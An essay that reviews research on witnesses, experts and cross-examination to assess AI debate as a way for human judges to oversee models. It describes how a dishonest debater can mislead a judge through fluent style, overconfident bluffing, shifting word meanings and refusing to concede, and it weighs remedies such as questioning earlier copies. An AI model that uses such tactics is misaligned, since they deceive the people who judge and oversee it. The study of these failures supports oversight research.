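O'Barr also compared ordinary formal speech with a "hypercorrect" style full of technical terms and pedantic word choices, such as calling someone "the client" instead of using a name. Mock jurors found experts who used the ordinary style more convincing, competent and intelligent.

Ease of reading can affect belief even when the words stay the same. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people short factual statements, such as that Osorno is in Chile, in colours that were easy or hard to read. People were more likely to judge the easily read ones true. The usual explanation is that true statements tend to be familiar and familiar statements are easy to take in, so people mistake ease for a sign of truth. Language models can write clear, grammatical prose for either side of almost any question,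 so false answers get this advantage too.

### Complexity and credentials

Jurors who cannot follow an expert's testimony can still consider the expert's qualifications. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) tested this with a mock trial that varied the expert's credentials and the complexity of the testimony. The highly qualified expert was more persuasive than the less qualified one only when the testimony was complex.

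Psychologists often explain this with the elaboration likelihood model, in which people either weigh the argument itself (the central route) or rely on cues such as who is speaking (the peripheral route). *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility* (Cain and Smith, 2025) reviews research suggesting that jurors rely more on the peripheral route when they can't understand the content, when it is full of jargon, or when they have no personal stake in the matter. Someone paid to judge debates on unfamiliar technical questions could easily meet all three conditions.

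Credentials affect verdicts less consistently than they affect credibility. Cain and Smith describe an experiment in which a more experienced fingerprint expert made the evidence seem stronger but did not change how guilty the defendant looked. In another, an expert witness in a capital murder case was more credible when more knowledgeable, but the sentence was unaffected. In their own experiment, 425 people read about a man with schizophrenia who had killed his former girlfriend's boyfriend. They all read the same testimony, from an expert described as having either strong or weak credentials. Their existing attitude to the insanity defence, rather than the expert's credentials, predicted their support for an insanity verdict.

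Debaters built from the same AI model have the same credentials, so a judge cannot use credentials to choose between them. The judge may instead rely on other easy cues, such as which speech is longer, cites more figures or sounds more professional. When the material is too complex for the judge to see that a rebuttal is correct, the rebuttal becomes one more technical claim to take on trust.

### When it is reasonable to judge by style

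In all these cases, people who struggle to assess what a speaker says judge something easier instead. This is often sensible. A patient who cannot evaluate a diagnosis does well to prefer a qualified doctor, and a detective should take a witness's first "I'm not sure" seriously.

A cue's value depends on how much more often it accompanies true claims than false ones. Suppose speakers sound certain in 80 per cent of their true claims and 40 per cent of their false ones. A judge who started at even odds should then be 67 per cent sure that a certain-sounding claim is true, because true claims are twice as likely to sound certain. If speakers learn to sound certain in 80 per cent of their false claims too, the cue carries no information and the judge should stay at 50 per cent. A judge who hasn't noticed the change will still be 67 per cent sure of each certain-sounding claim, although only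 half of them are true.

Style is therefore most useful when speakers cannot easily control it, or when they are penalized for misusing it. Medical qualifications take years to earn, and a colleague who is often confident but wrong loses people's trust. A debate judge has neither protection if the debaters write equally well and the judge never learns which past answers were right. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that people can use tone, confidence and crispness to judge human experts in unfamiliar fields. It lists as an open question whether similar signals exist for AI models, possibly inside the network instead of in its text.

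### Trust in AI answers

The probability a model assigns to an answer may be useful information, but users do not normally see it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used this probability to measure models' confidence and compared it with readers' confidence in the answers. Participants read an answer with the model's explanation and estimated the chance that it was correct. The questions were hard, and the models got between 50 and 63 per cent right.

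The table below shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of .5 means confidence did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

| Questions and model | Readers' confidence | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | .589 | .751 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | .602 | .746 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | .592 | .781 |

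These scores are comparable to the percentage of correct choices between a lie and a truth. Readers of AI explanations scored about 59 or 60 per cent, only slightly better than the 56 or 57 per cent estimated earlier for people choosing between a lying and a truthful stranger. The comparison is rough because the correct and wrong answers here belonged to different questions. The models' own probabilities contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but little of it was in their explanations.

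In a second experiment, with 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of different lengths that began by saying the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Readers' confidence closely followed this wording. Readers were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones (typically 115 and 34 words for GPT-3.5), and least confident when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average score was .54 with long explanations and .57 with none.

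These three models' error rates are out of date, because much stronger models have replaced them. The participants' behaviour is less likely to have changed, because most of them lacked the knowledge to assess the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the same answer as the model 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time.

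### When both debaters are equally fluent

All of these readers saw one answer at a time, as in consultancy. In a debate between two copies of one model, style gives the judge less reason to prefer either side. This prevents some mistakes, but the arguments are just as hard to assess.

A simple extension of the signal detection model shows how much the judge might gain. Suppose the judge's impression of each debater depends partly on content, with a discrimination of *d′*, and partly on style that has nothing to do with the truth. Let *v* be the variance that style adds, compared with a variance of 1 for the rest of the impression. If the two impressions are independent, the chance of choosing correctly is

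P(correct) = Φ(*d′*/√(2(1 + *v*)))

A judge with a *d′* of 0.5 is right about 60 per cent of the time when style adds as much variation as everything else (*v* = 1), and about 64 per cent of the time when the debaters' styles are identical (*v* = 0). A judge with a *d′* of 0 is right half the time in both cases. Equal fluency therefore helps only judges who can already assess some of the argument.

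It could even lower accuracy if honesty training makes the debater with the false answer hedge more, because the judge would lose that clue. Two copies of a model also may not sound equally good on every question. A popular misconception may be easier to defend fluently than an unfamiliar truth, because the model has read many explanations of the misconception.

### Possible remedies

Warning judges about confident wording may not work, even though it is the easiest remedy. *Effects of jury warnings on perceptions of eyewitness credibility* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants read a general warning and others read a specific one about how confidence relates to accuracy. The specific warnings did not change how participants saw the witnesses.

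Length limits are already common in debate experiments. The results from Steyvers and colleagues support them, since longer explanations increased trust without improving judgement. But too strict a limit could remove useful material. The long explanations in that experiment mostly added reasoning that readers could not check, whereas a debater may need space to quote a passage that the judge can verify. Even a generous limit, if it is equal for both sides, prevents one debater from looking better just by writing more.

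Another approach is to make expressions of confidence more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the explanation's wording matched the model's own confidence, so that readers saw "not sure" when the model gave its answer a low probability. Compared with readers of ordinary explanations, these readers made better calibrated estimates and were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because knowing that an answer was doubtful did not give them a better one. A debate also gives judges an alternative answer, so the same information might be more useful there.

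This worked because the wording came from a probability that the model had not chosen in order to persuade anyone. A debater that picks its own wording would need a reason to be honest. One possibility is to have it attach a probability *q* to each factual claim, check some of the claims later, and score them by the logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues use for judges, with log₂ *q* points for a true claim and log₂(1 − *q*) for a false one. If the claim's real chance of being true is *p*, the expected score is

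*p* log₂ *q* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *q*)

which is highest when *q* equals *p*. A debater that says 95 per cent when the real figure is 50 loses about 1.2 points on average compared with an honest one. It will still bluff if winning the debate is worth more than that. The scheme also depends on someone being able to establish which claims are true, at least for a sample, and those may not be the claims that decide the hardest debates. Showing the judge each debater's past record would use the same information differently, and the experiments by Tenney and colleagues suggest that people would take notice of it.

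A third model could also rewrite both speeches in one plain style before the judge reads them. This would remove differences in fluency and tone more thoroughly than a length limit. The rewriting model would have to preserve quotations and reasoning, and it might accidentally repair a weak argument or damage a good one by simplifying it. Deleting every "I am not sure" would make the debaters sound alike, but it would also remove the kind of wording that helped readers when it matched the confidence of the model that wrote it.

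## Whether cross-examination and questioning expose false claims

In court, a witness who sounds certain still has to face cross-examination, which is questioning by the other side's lawyer. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Many lawyers also believe it poses no problem for a truthful witness.

Questioning can reveal a contradiction within an account or between the account and other evidence, and it can draw out information the witness omitted. It can also make an accurate witness look unreliable or change a correct answer. A witness giving way is therefore evidence of a false account only if it happens more often with false accounts than with true ones. *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) explains that a cross-examining lawyer tries to get the witness to agree with helpful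 facts and to discredit unhelpful evidence or the person who gave it. A lawyer can pursue both aims even when the witness is right.

### Accurate witnesses who change their answers

In 2003, Zajac and Hayne tested how cross-examination affects accurate answers. They took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked each child to describe the visit and then answer four yes-or-no questions. After another eight months, each child watched a recording of that interview, and an interviewer tried to talk the child out of all four answers, right or wrong. If a child remembered trying on handcuffs, for example, the interviewer might suggest that someone had told the child to say so.

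Under this pressure, 85 per cent of the children changed at least one answer and 33 per cent changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a mistake, so a changed answer did not indicate that the first had been wrong. Their accuracy after cross-examination did not differ significantly from guessing, even among children whose first answers had all been right. When Zajac and Hayne repeated the experiment with nine- and ten-year-olds, the children changed wrong answers more often than right ones but still gave up 43 per cent of their correct answers.

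Forgetting explains little of this. In another experiment described by Zajac and colleagues, some children simply answered the original questions a second time. Their accuracy also fell, but cross-examination reduced accuracy several times as much. Children did equally badly whether cross-examination came within three days of the first interview or eight months later. When someone else asked the original questions again a week after the cross-examination, accuracy returned to its earlier level. The children apparently still remembered what had happened but had given in to the cross-examiner.

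Cross-examination can make a child abandon a lie. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, researchers coached some children to report a misdeed they had not seen, or to deny one they had seen. Among children who had lied, cross-examination produced more true reports than repeating the first interview did. But it also led uncoached children to retract true allegations.

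Adults also change correct answers under cross-examination. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), Valentine and Maras showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some then discussed it with another witness who, unknown to them, had seen a slightly different version, which made their recollections less accurate. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined all the students, trying to change their testimony on four points. Nearly three-quarters changed at least one. Both the students who had discussed the video and those who had not changed correct as well as incorrect answers, and afterwards the two groups were equally accurate. The sample is small, and the students had less at stake than witnesses in a real trial, who might resist more firmly.

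Some of the harm may come from confusing wording. Kebbell and Giles (2000) found that adults gave fewer correct answers to questions with negatives or double negatives, such as "Did the woman not have black hair?" They found no loss of accuracy from leading questions, but Wheatcroft and Woods (2010) did.

Cross-examination might still be useful if jurors could tell which witnesses it had shaken for good reason. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022) tested this in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*. They showed 128 people testimony from accurate and mistaken eyewitnesses, some of whom had received feedback suggesting that they had identified the right person. Under cross-examination, most of the eyewitnesses admitted that the feedback might have influenced their recollections. Yet people who saw the cross-examination were no better at distinguishing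 accurate witnesses from mistaken ones than those who saw only the original testimony, possibly because an accurate witness who has received feedback can truthfully make the same admission.

Preparing for cross-examination can also make a mistaken witness more convincing. In a 1981 experiment that Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe, Wells and colleagues staged a theft and told some of the witnesses to rehearse their answers because a lawyer would try to discredit them. Witnesses who had identified the wrong person were more confident if they had received this advice.

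### Withholding evidence until the suspect has committed

Questioning exposes lies better when the questioner already has evidence and uses it carefully. Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, reports four studies of lie detection in interrogations, three of them on how interviewers can use evidence. Her method, the strategic use of evidence, relies on the tendency of guilty suspects to avoid or deny incriminating facts they think the interviewer does not know, whereas innocent suspects tend to describe what happened, including facts that look bad for them.

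The mock crime in one of her experiments shows how this works. Guilty participants went to a shop and stole money from a briefcase. Innocent participants visited the same shop and had to touch the briefcase while doing something harmless. There was therefore true evidence against both groups: witnesses had seen them in the shop, and their fingerprints were on the briefcase. A strategic interview about such a theft would run as follows:

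1. The interviewer reads the case file, picks out the incriminating facts and plans questions about them.
2. The interviewer asks the suspect to describe the day, without mentioning any evidence. A guilty suspect may leave out the shop.
3. The interviewer asks specific questions, still without revealing the evidence. Did the suspect go into any shops? Did the suspect see or touch a briefcase?
4. Once the suspect has answered, the interviewer reveals the witness statements and fingerprints and compares them with the account.

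An innocent suspect can say, "Yes, I moved the briefcase to reach something behind it," but a guilty suspect who has denied entering the shop has to explain the fingerprints. If the interviewer had started with the fingerprints, the guilty suspect could have made up the same explanation.

In that experiment, observers who watched recorded interviews with late disclosure were right 61.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for early disclosure. In a further experiment, published in 2006, Hartwig and colleagues gave half of 82 police trainees about three hours of training in the full method. Each trainee then interviewed one suspect. The trained group judged 85.4 per cent of suspects correctly and the untrained group 56.1 per cent, although both had read the case file.

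These results also show how informative an interviewer's disbelief was. Trained interviewers disbelieved about 86 per cent of the liars and 15 per cent of the truth-tellers, so their disbelief was nearly six times as likely when the suspect was lying. For untrained interviewers, the figures were 55 and 43 per cent, a ratio of only about 1.3. If only 10 in every 100 suspects were guilty, even the trained interviewers would disbelieve more innocent people (13 or 14) than guilty ones (about nine).

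Later research supports the basic effect, but its size is uncertain. In *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021), Oleszkiewicz and Watson combined the available experiments. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, and did so more when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than when they revealed it at the start. Oleszkiewicz and Watson urge caution about the size of some effects because they found signs that smaller studies reported larger results, which can happen when researchers publish small studies mainly if the results are striking. More contradictions do not guarantee more correct judgements, since an interviewer has to notice them and rule out honest mistakes.

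### Questions that lead to confessions

Levine and colleagues report even higher accuracy when experts choose the questions. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes the experiment, in which students took a difficult quiz for cash prizes and had a chance to cheat when the researcher left the room. An expert interrogator then questioned each student for about four minutes, asking how the student knew the correct answers, how someone might cheat, and what the student's quiz partner would say when interviewed next. The interrogator also suggested that cheating for money would be less serious than cheating to sabotage the study.

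*Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports that an expert judged all 33 students correctly in the first experiment. In the second, five other experts judged whether cheating had occurred across 89 interviews and were right 97.8 per cent of the time. Students who watched recordings averaged 79.1 per cent accuracy in the first experiment and 93.6 per cent in the second.

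Most of this accuracy comes from confessions. All four cheats in the first experiment confessed, as did the culprits in 34 of the 40 cases of cheating in the second, and nobody confessed falsely. Someone who judged only by whether the person confessed would have been right in all 33 interviews in the first experiment and in 83 of the 89 in the second (93.3 per cent). The experts' questions were clearly effective, but the results provide little evidence of how well people can recognise a liar who refuses to confess. A debater trained to win has a strong reason to refuse, because admitting that its answer is wrong would normally lose the debate.

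Poor questions can make judgements worse. *Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare) reports six experiments in which subtle differences in questioning could move accuracy predictably above or below chance. Questions chosen to separate liars from truth-tellers produced accuracy above 70 per cent. But Levine (2014) notes in *Active Deception Detection* that most studies find accuracy only slightly above chance, including those in which people take an active part.

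### Ambiguous claims in AI debate

The strategic use of evidence does not carry over directly to debates between two copies of a model that have read the same story. A suspect contradicts fingerprint evidence because he does not know that the interviewer has it, whereas each debater knows every passage its opponent could quote. The cross-examination that Barnes and Christiano designed for debate relies instead on the debater not knowing how the opponent will use the answer it gives.

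When Barnes and colleagues watched people debate physics problems, the dishonest debater often avoided the honest debater's questions by pretending not to understand them or by asking new ones. The researchers therefore tried a stricter format in which the debaters pick one disputed claim, debate it, then pick a smaller claim within it, and so on until the judge has only a narrow point to decide. But each side had just 250 characters for its argument in a round, and the dishonest debater could exploit any vague wording.

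For example, a debater might wrongly claim that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The first count is right (2, 3 and 5). The second is right only if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, in which case the total counts 5 twice. The debater can say that the range includes 5 if the opponent attacks the second count, and that it doesn't if the opponent attacks the addition.

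The same thing happened in a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. "Displacement" here is the volume of water the iceberg pushes aside, and the argument works only if the word changes meaning halfway through.

| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
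|---|---|---|
| Water pushed aside by the ice and trapped air | No | Yes |
| Water pushed aside by the ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |

The honest debater could explain all this, but the explanation takes up space and a judge new to the subject may not follow it. Barnes and colleagues found that explanations did not work reliably. Judges could not simply penalise ambiguity either, because honest debaters also write ambiguous sentences.

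### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, the honest debater can question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent wrote the disputed sentence, so the copy knows nothing that happened later. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" counts the trapped air or only the ice. If the copy says it counts only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilled water. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases.

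The copy cannot choose the more convenient meaning because it does not know which step the honest debater will attack. The honest debater can show the judge any contradiction between different copies' answers, or quote a copy's refusal to answer. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge has to read only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

In theory, this lets debate settle much larger problems. A computation might have 2*ⁿ* steps, with even a single intermediate state too long for the judge to read. A dishonest debater gives the wrong final result and describes the halfway state vaguely. Without cross-examination, the debater can keep changing what the description means. If copies of the debater from the start of the debate consistently give the same details of every state, the debater has in effect committed to the whole computation without writing it down. The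 honest debater can then repeatedly halve the disputed part, as in the earlier example of counting primes, until the judge only has to check a single step. For a computation of about a million steps, this takes 20 halvings.

Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends the class of problems that ideal debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. This result relies on each debater knowing how the other would answer because both are copies of the same model. Real copies may know less about each other if each spends its effort on its own side. The honest debater must also find the error in its opponent's case, which may be impossible if the argument is obfuscated.

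The rules also leave some room to undermine an honest debater, because its opponent may ask it the same question perhaps ten times and show the judge only one answer. If an honest debater misunderstands a question 5 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of at least one bad answer in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. That answer could lose it the debate, because under the rules judges must assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, and decide against a debater if there is compelling evidence that it did. Showing the judge all ten answers would make an occasional slip easier to distinguish from a deliberate change of meaning.

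### Why courts and human debaters cannot reproduce it

A court can compare testimony with an earlier statement, but only on questions that someone asked at the time. Nobody can return a witness to his earlier state of mind and ask what he meant by a particular word. By the trial, he may have talked to lawyers, heard about other evidence and worked out why the question matters. Strategic interviewers partly avoid this problem by asking before they reveal what they know, but they can do so only once with each suspect. The operator of a language model can rerun the same model on the earlier part of the transcript and ask what it meant, as many times as necessary. If the model reasoned privately before writing, the rerun would need that reasoning too, or the model might have to guess what it originally meant.

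Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes for human debaters. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the sentence in question. The opponent then settles on a meaning, and the two debaters replay the debate from there. Both sides have to act in good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back and prevent the debate from ending.

In the other version, each debater has a partner who leaves the room at the start. If debater A suspects that B has changed a definition, B's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed sentence, along with B's notes, and answers the same question. A's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from B's partner. A's team wins if the guess is right. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version and expected problems. One is that a random guess is right half the time, so a debater who expects to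 lose could gain by making a baseless challenge. B's partner may also honestly understand a phrase differently from B.

### Evidence that it helps in debate

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. They do not report how often judges chose correctly with and without it. They wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and they were still changing the rules. They also suspected that the game might have no stable best strategy, because a debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies.

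The UK's AI Security Institute has asked researchers to test whether the benefit of cross-examination is real. In its research agenda, it points out that more recent experiments with human debaters, such as those by Michael and colleagues, did not use cross-examination. It also warns that a test with human debaters needs careful design because researchers cannot take a complete snapshot of a person's mind. Using AI debaters with human judges would avoid that difficulty. The most useful comparison would give two groups of judges the same questions and the same amount to read, but let the debaters question earlier copies in only one group.

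### Questions from the judge

The evidence for letting the judge ask the questions is weaker, although this seems simpler. In several AI debate experiments, questions from the judge have had little effect on accuracy. In the early debates run by Barnes and colleagues, judges who could interact with the debaters still made unreliable decisions, even when they were intelligent, motivated and spent about an hour on a debate. Michael and colleagues also allowed judges to ask questions, but in both debate and consultancy, so comparing the two does not show whether the questions helped.

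Experience in police interviewing does not solve the problem. In another of Hartwig's studies, 30 police officers with an average of nearly 22 years' service questioned suspects however they liked. They judged 56.7 per cent correctly, the same percentage as when they watched recordings of their colleagues' interviews.

A debate judge has less information than these officers. The judge may not know which claim is doubtful, which word has two meanings, or what a revealing answer would look like. An opponent who understands the subject often knows all of this. UK AISI lists several open questions about people who query a stronger model, including whether querying helps them judge its answers and whether they choose the most informative questions.

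The judge's one advantage as a questioner is having no side to defend. An opponent may ask a question to confuse the judge or to make a correct answer look evasive, as lawyers sometimes do with witnesses. A judge who asks what a word means probably wants to know. But both debaters also learn from the question what the judge has failed to understand, and the dishonest debater can adapt its next speech. Putting the judge's question to earlier copies of both debaters would keep the answers from depending on what the debaters had since learned about the judge.

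## Whether opposing experts help jurors

A judge who doesn't know what to ask may do better by hearing two experts argue. In many trials, each side hires an expert, the experts disagree, and the jury has to decide who is right. This is the courtroom situation closest to AI debate. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* calls the expert's role a paradox, because jurors need help with matters they don't understand, yet have to resolve the experts' conflicts themselves.

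American law assumes that opposing experts can help jurors. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. The justices expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to protect jurors from any that was admitted. The psychologist Margaret Kovera, who has spent much of her career testing these assumptions, reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. The trial judges she surveyed were as willing to admit a flawed study as a sound one. Among the lawyers, 95 per cent said they would try to exclude the study, whatever its quality, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as they questioned the flawed ones.

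### Telling sensitisation from scepticism

An opposing expert could affect jurors in two ways. Jurors might become sensitised, giving less weight to bad studies in particular, or they might become sceptical and give less weight to every study. To find out which happens, researchers vary both the quality of the study and the presence of the opposing expert. Suppose mock jurors rate how much weight a study deserves, from 0 to 100. These invented ratings show the two possible outcomes:

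| | Sound study | Flawed study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Opposing expert, jurors sensitised | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Opposing expert, jurors sceptical | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The flawed study loses about 20 points whether jurors become sensitised to flaws or sceptical in general, so an experiment that used only flawed studies could not distinguish the two effects. The change in the difference between sound and flawed studies, which statisticians call an interaction, distinguishes them. Here it is 21 points if jurors become sensitised and zero if they become sceptical. It separates discrimination from a general leaning towards disbelief, as *d′* does in lie-detection research.

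In one mock sexual assault trial, 155 participants heard invalid expert testimony about a hair comparison. More of them voted not guilty when a defence expert explained the limits of the evidence, whereas instructions from the trial judge had no effect. The defence expert helped here, but the testimony was always invalid, so the result doesn't show whether the same criticism would have been just as damaging to a valid comparison.

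### Opposing experts mostly make jurors sceptical

Levett and Kovera ran the fuller experiment in 2008, using a written trial transcript. They varied the quality of the defence expert's research. Mock jurors read either no opposing testimony, a standard opposing expert for the prosecution, or an opposing expert who criticised the defence expert's methods. They convicted more often when there was an opposing expert, regardless of whether that expert discussed the methods or whether the methods were sound. The opposing expert reduced the influence of both sound and flawed research.

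*Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reports three studies with different materials, including a sexual harassment trial and a first-degree murder trial. A traditional opposing expert again made people sceptical of all the expert testimony. Levett also tried to improve the safeguard by correcting for the effects of jurors' attitudes and the experts' credentials, but concluded only that these changes might have potential.

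In *Expert Evidence*, Kovera traces the scepticism to two beliefs that opposing experts seem to bring to mind. One is that experts are hired guns who say what their side pays them to say. The other is that scientists have not reached a consensus if two of them disagree in court.

Disagreement between experts is a weaker reason for doubt when a party can easily find someone to disagree. If opposing experts came forward against 90 per cent of flawed studies but only 30 per cent of sound ones, an opponent's appearance would triple the odds that a study was flawed. If a party could always hire an opponent, the appearance of one would not change those odds. AI debate is like the second case because the rules supply an opponent for every answer. A judge should therefore learn only from what the debaters say, since they would disagree whether or not the answer was right.

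A jury that doubts both experts can still find against the side with the burden of proof, but a debate judge who doubts both debaters can usually only guess or fall back on an existing opinion.

Jurors can do better if someone shows them the problem clearly enough. According to the Association for Psychological Science article, Jones and Kovera found in 2015 that an opposing expert did sensitise mock jurors when a visual demonstration took them through the flaws in a study and explained why each one undermined the conclusion. Scientifically informed cross-examination has had mixed results:

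- It helped jurors to recognise that a study lacked a control group.
- It did not help them to recognise poor construct validity, which means that a test does not measure what it is supposed to measure.
- It did not help them to recognise an unreliable psychological test, meaning one that gives inconsistent results.

A missing control group may simply be easier to explain than an unreliable test. If a researcher reports that men behaved badly after seeing sexual images at work, anyone can understand why it matters how they would have behaved otherwise. To judge whether an intelligence test is reliable enough, a juror needs to know how psychologists measure reliability and what figure is normal. The two criticisms may be equally correct, but a juror can follow only the first without help.

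### When competition reveals the truth in theory

Economists have worked out conditions under which even a naive judge can rely on opposing parties. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the conventional belief that competition between opposing parties brings out all the relevant information. They assume the information is verifiable, which means a party can withhold a fact but cannot fake one.

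Suppose a man says a factory has contaminated his well. A laboratory tested the well three times and found solvent only once, and both sides have all three signed reports. The more contaminated the jury thinks the well is, the more money it will award.

If only the factory presents evidence, it will produce the two clean reports. A shrewd jury that knows about the third test will infer that the test found solvent, because otherwise the factory would have produced that report too, but a jury that has never heard of the third test will decide that the well is clean. If the owner can also present evidence, he will produce the missing report, and the jury will have all three even if it knew nothing about the tests and trusted everybody.

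The same reasoning applies whatever the tests found. The factory has a reason to correct a jury that overestimates the contamination, and the owner has a reason to correct one that underestimates it. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, the condition for full revelation is that, in every possible state of the world, some party wants that state to be known. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between the parties is not generally enough to inform an unsophisticated or ill-informed judge, but that it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

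Without an opponent, the judge has to notice what is missing, and people are not very good at this. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) found that people were not suspicious enough when a sender withheld information, so senders often withheld it. People slowly improved when the researchers told them after each round what the sender had withheld. A judge in consultancy would also need to be suspicious of omissions, but would not normally get this feedback.

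All of this depends on the reports being genuine. If each side's expert can assert any result, the owner's expert will say that the well is contaminated and the factory's expert will say that it is clean, whatever the truth, so the jury learns nothing from them. Vaccari (2023) points out that a decision maker can rely on well-informed opponents when misreporting is prohibitively difficult or risky, but that it often isn't. Expert testimony falls somewhere in between, because inventing laboratory data is risky but giving a one-sided interpretation of the data is fairly safe. Similarly, in debates about a hidden story, software can confirm that a quotation is accurate but not that it means what a debater says it means.

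Adding another party can also leave the decision maker worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when disclosing evidence is costly, because each party may disclose less when it expects the other to disclose more.

Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, find another problem when a party can attack its opponent's evidence and the opponent cannot reply. If a court is ready to accept 100 claims, 30 of which should fail because the claimant has withheld evidence, it will make 30 mistakes. A cross-examiner wants as many claims as possible to fail, so the best tactic is to ask questions harsh enough to trip up some honest claimants too, until the court thinks a claimant who does badly is as likely to be honest as not. If the questions defeat 25 of the 30 bad claims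 and 25 of the 70 good ones, the court still makes 30 mistakes, but 25 of them now favour the cross-examiner.

In Fluet and Lanzi's model, claimants who expect this treatment also put less effort into finding evidence, so decisions get worse overall. A right of reply reduces the court's mistakes with the evidence it has, but claimants still have less reason to look for more. For AI debate, this supports letting a debater answer every serious attack before the judge decides.

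### An experiment with paid experts

Mock trials rarely have a correct verdict, so Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) used mathematics questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, in *Competition in the Courtroom*. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each question. They won 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for a blank.

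Before each question, the researchers picked two participants to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert, the ally, earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every listener who got it wrong. The other, the adversary, had the opposite incentives. Each expert then recommended an answer to the listeners, who knew that one expert was on their side but not which one. The experts changed with each question so that nobody could build a reputation.

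The researchers also tried several additions to this basic competition. In some sessions, experts paid a $1, $5 or $15 penalty for recommending the wrong answer. In others, the experimenter checked the recommendations, always or half the time, and silently replaced any false ones with the truth. In a third variation, the experts exchanged reasons and each had three chances to argue before the listeners read the transcript.

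The table shows estimated earnings per question in cents. "Weaker" participants had SAT mathematics scores below the median, and "stronger" participants had scores above it. A question counts as hard if fewer than half of the people working alone got it right. Guessing would earn nothing on average. A few estimates exceed the 50-cent maximum because they come from a statistical model.

| Condition | Weaker participants | Stronger participants | Easy questions | Hard questions |
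|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Competing experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Competition with $15 penalty | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Competition with $1 penalty | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Competition, always checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Competition with free exchange of reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |

Competition alone did not help the weaker participants. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, an earlier analysis of the same experiments with 324 participants, did find that competition could improve accuracy, but mainly when both experts recommended the same answer. Listeners seem to have assumed that matching recommendations were true, and they were nearly always right, because adversaries sometimes told the truth and both experts lied only twice. A debate that assigns the two sides opposite answers would remove this benefit.

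Penalties worked mainly by changing what the experts said. An adversary could gain at most $11 by deceiving all 11 listeners, the difference between losing $5.50 and winning $5.50. A $15 penalty therefore made lying a losing strategy, and listeners could trust what they heard. A $1 penalty should have left many lies profitable, yet it made experts more truthful by about as much. Perhaps the students disliked openly breaking a rule. A debater trained to maximise its reward might still lie whenever lying paid more than the penalty, so relying on small penalties in AI debate would be unwise.

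Without a penalty, the threat of being checked did not make experts significantly more truthful. Listeners still benefited because the experimenter corrected the lies before listeners heard them.

Small differences between the conditions mean little, since each group answered its own subset of the questions. For instance, when the experimenter checked half the time and fined any liars he caught, listeners earned 43 cents on hard questions with a $1 fine but only 14 cents with a $2 fine. There is no obvious reason a larger fine would work so much worse.

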